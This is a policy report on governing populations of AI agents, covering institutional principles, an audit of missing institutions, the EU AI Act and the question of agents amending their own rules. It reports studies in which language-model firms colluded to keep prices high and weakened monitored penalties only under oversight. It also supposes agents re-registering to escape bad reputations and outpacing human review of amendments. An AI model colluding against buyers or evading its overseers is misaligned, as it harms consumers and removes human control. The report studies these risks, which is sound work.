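| Members contribute to what they share | Agents must review papers before submitting their own | Agents must report on past trades before listing more goods |
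| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors record their reasons, and authors can appeal | Owners can appeal to an independent body if the operator suspends their agents |
| Different functions stay separate | One process checks whether a finding is sound, and another decides how much attention it deserves | Whoever certifies the cameras does not rank them in search results |
| Judgements are diverse and independent | Reviewers have different operators and, where possible, different models | Ten agents running on one model do not count as ten witnesses |
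| Members can criticise and correct errors | Agents earn rewards for repeating studies, and the record can change | The operator reverses faulty trades and warns later buyers |
| Humans set the purposes | People choose research goals, and agents choose methods | Owners decide what to buy, and agents decide how to bargain |
| Institutions learn and adapt | Researchers compare rules by experiment | The operator tries a new rule in part of the market first |

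Support for these principles comes from human societies, and Törnberg warns that it may not carry over to agents. A villager who cheats the neighbours has to keep living among them, but an agent with a bad reputation could return as a copy with a new name. Törnberg would therefore hold an identifiable person or organisation responsible for each agent. The principles could also backfire if agents that had to write reviews wrote careless ones or agreed to praise one another's work.

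Researchers can test such rules more easily on agents than on people, by putting the same agents to work under different rules and comparing the results. Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that applies five of the principles and publishes a log of its decisions. It illustrates how the rules could work but does not yet show that they work well.

### Sixteen institutions

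*Governance by Design*, an April 2026 proposal by Anbang Ruan, starts from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that every lasting society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan assigns four institutions to each task.

| Task | What its four institutions would do | Functions found around OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain resources | Fund shared services; check that agents' tools work; encourage new services; maintain technical standards | 5 of 16 |
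| Pursue common goals | Pay for governance; carry out policy and handle incidents; make binding decisions; maintain a constitution | 3 of 16 |
| Hold members together | Hear competing interests; grant membership and punish violations; settle disputes and appeals; set standards for identity | 3 of 16 |
| Preserve values | Certify that tools are safe; prepare new agents before they join; bring moral concerns to humans; detect changes in agents' values | 1 of 16 |

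Ruan examined more than fifty projects around OpenClaw, the software behind most of Moltbook's agents, to see how much of this already exists. For each institution, Ruan looked for four functions: technical infrastructure, active operation, coordination with other institutions and a basis in stated values. Across all the institutions, only 12 of 64 functions were present, with the count ranging from 11 under stricter scoring to 19 under more generous scoring. There were ways to punish harmful behaviour but no courts or appeals, and no institution coordinated with any other. Ruan's explanation is that developers can make money from payment tools but not from monitoring values.

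The count shows what is missing by the standard of Parsons's theory, but nobody has established that an agent population needs all sixteen institutions, as Ruan accepts. An agent population that stayed cooperative and aligned with human values while having fewer than eight of them would be evidence against the theory.

A regulator might therefore prefer to start with a few institutions, but some combinations could be worse than having none. *Governance by Design* gives the example of membership rules without courts, which could let an operator expel an agent while its owner has no way to object. Identity checks, penalties and appeals would be a sensible minimum, because each is unsafe or ineffective without the others.

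### Whether agents follow the rules

Agents that follow the rules could lose business to agents that ignore them, as Alder, the parts supplier that reviewed every order, lost customers to Birch. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) therefore argues for putting as much work into the conditions and incentives around agents as into making each one well behaved.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules change how agents behave. The study simulated markets in which two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of several goods to produce. The firms could compete, or they could collude by specialising in different goods and keeping prices high.

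The researchers ran the markets 90 times under each of three arrangements. With no rules, severe collusion occurred in half the runs. Telling the models in writing not to collude did not reliably reduce it. In the third arrangement, software monitored the firms' public behaviour, applied published penalties when it found signs of collusion, and gave offenders a way to regain good standing. Severe collusion then occurred in five of the 90 runs (5.6%).

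This is good evidence that a licence should require monitoring and penalties as well as written rules. But the researchers were testing their own framework, and each market had only two firms. The firms also couldn't move to an unmonitored market or vote to abolish the penalties, as members of a large population might.

### Whether someone harmed by many agents could get redress

Andrea Baronchelli, who co-wrote the study in which agents agreed on conventions without a leader, proposes a test for any such system of rules in *Who governs the swarm?* (2026). The test is whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can "reach someone with the authority to put it right". Nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of bargains, even though an owner authorises each bargain. In one experiment that Baronchelli cites, language-model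 agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and small changes to harmless-looking instructions affected how far prices rose.

If 10,000 people each pay $200 for a camera that would have cost $185 had the sellers' agents competed properly, they lose $150,000 together, but nobody will sue over $15. If one buyer complains to the company that made her shopping agent, the company can reply that the agent found the best price available. The seller can reply that it made no agreement with other sellers. That is often a good defence, because competition law in Europe and the United States generally punishes agreements between firms, and merely responding to one another's prices is not an agreement.

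The market's operator could help by changing the rules, for example by delaying when sellers' agents see one another's prices. But if the operator earns a commission on each sale, it gains from high prices. The camera market would therefore fail Baronchelli's test unless a regulator could order the operator to change its rules and make the sellers repay the buyers.

Even a regulator with that power might receive no complaints, because people may not know they have lost anything. In some runs of Project Deal, Anthropic randomly assigned participants a stronger or weaker model. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one, yet people with weaker agents gave their deals almost the same fairness ratings as everyone else. A regulator would have to look for such harms itself, perhaps by sending several agents to make the same purchase and comparing the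 results.

People without an agent could be harmed too. Baronchelli cites research in which language models, choosing between comparable products and papers, favoured descriptions written by language models more than human judges did. A job applicant who wrote her own letter might lose out because of such a preference. To pass the test, a system of rules would have to let her complain about agents she had never used.

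Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law could treat a coordinated group of agents as a single entity, like a corporation. The camera buyers would then not have to prove which agent raised the price. But a court would have to decide which agents belonged to the group, and the group would need money to compensate the buyers. A 1% levy on the $2 million of camera sales would raise $20,000, less than a seventh of what the buyers lost. Most of the compensation would therefore have to come from the sellers who gained.

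### What the EU AI Act can reach

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the Act does not define "agent" but that its definition of an AI system covers agents. The Act mainly regulates individual systems and the general-purpose models that many of them run on.

Most of the Act's duties on systems apply only to those classed as high-risk, such as systems that help to run courts or decide who gets into a school. An agent that only buys cameras would usually fall outside this class. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that draft guidelines would class general-purpose agents as high-risk unless their makers genuinely exclude high-risk uses. In June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

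The rules on models come closer to addressing harms between agents. Providers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary code of practice, under which they consider collusion with other AI systems as a possible source of serious risk. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. A provider can test its own model for a tendency to collude, but it cannot easily reproduce a live market of other companies' agents. The code also mentions safeguards for groups of agents, such as identifying them and monitoring incidents, but does not require providers to adopt any.

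The Act would do little for the camera buyers. Companies must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system or model. The high price came from many agents responding to one another, so each company could say its own product had worked as intended. A $15 overcharge would probably not count as a serious incident either, because the Act reserves that term for harms such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. Most of the agents' owners would also be exempt from the Act's duties for users, because they use AI for private purposes.

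Enforcement is also divided. National authorities generally supervise high-risk systems, while the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and systems whose maker also built the underlying model. The agents in a single market could have several supervisors, with none of them responsible for the market as a whole.

The Act can therefore cover a collective harm traceable to a faulty model or a high-risk system, but not one that arises when every agent works as intended. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that rules built around separate models and systems will probably miss many of the risks of agents in real use. The EU could close part of this gap by requiring the operators of agent markets to monitor and correct collective outcomes.

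### Who would write the rules and enforce them abroad

Who can write the rules depends on how many organisations are involved. Gradient Institute distinguishes three settings. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can set and enforce rules alone. When several organisations share a market, they must agree on rules, and none can directly control the others' agents. The open internet has no central authority, and some failures there affect whole populations of agents.

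Companies will probably write many of the rules, because they understand the technology and can spare the staff. Industry supplies most of the members of the European committee that drafts technical standards for the AI Act. More than a thousand people and organisations contributed to the EU's code of practice, but critics complained that leading American companies had privileged access to the drafters. Rules for agent markets also affect people who own no agents and will not help write the rules. Legislators could protect them by setting the most important conditions themselves, such as spending limits, identity checks and a right of appeal, and leaving technical details to the operators.

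Enforcement is harder when agents run abroad or have no fixed location. The self-funding agents described in *Sovereign Agents* (2026) run on blockchain networks and decentralised hardware, without needing permission from any single human authority. France, for example, could not make such an agent obey a spending limit, but it could forbid French shops and banks from dealing with unregistered agents, an approach that Tomašev and colleagues mention. The AI Act already works partly this way, since it applies to foreign companies if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use their systems' outputs.

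Requiring registration suits large economies best. A market that makes 30% of its sales in the EU has a strong reason to register its agents there, but it might stop serving a country that accounts for 1%. Small countries could accept one another's registrations to save costs. Agents would then register wherever the checks were weakest, unless the countries agreed on a minimum standard and inspected one another's registrars.

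### When agents amend their own rules

A population of agents could change some of its rules and still be a delegated population. Törnberg borrows Ostrom's distinction between operational rules, which cover everyday dealings, and constitutional rules, which determine who has authority. For example, agents that trade cameras might vote on how long a seller must reserve an item, while humans decide who may vote, which subjects a vote can cover and whether the result stands.

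Humans could formally keep these powers but lose them in practice if the agents worked too fast. If agents passed 400 amendments a day and the operator's staff could review only five, 395 would take effect unread under a rule that let amendments stand unless someone objected. Requiring approval first would keep unread amendments from taking effect. *Governance by Design* also suggests delaying constitutional changes, which would give people time to object.

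Small amendments can also add up. If each vote could raise the camera market's $200 spending limit by 5%, fifty votes would take it to about $2,300, more than the owners had at stake when there was no limit. A ceiling that only humans could change would prevent this.

The agents would stop being a delegated population once humans could no longer reject their amendments without unacceptable consequences, even if the operator still had a formal veto. But they would not form a fully autonomous society while their owners still told them what to buy.

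Törnberg and Ruan both let humans decide the population's basic purposes. A government willing to go further could give up control over the agents' dealings with one another and keep control of the population's boundary with the outside world. The agents could then write their own trading rules and even choose their own goals, but they could not raise the amount of human money at risk, admit unregistered agents or keep inspectors out.

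A pilot could test whether such a boundary holds. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small trials with a defined purpose, such as managing the electricity on a university campus. The university could let agents rewrite their trading rules for a term while keeping its old control system ready. During the term, staff could try without warning to reverse a rule change and take control of the electricity supply.
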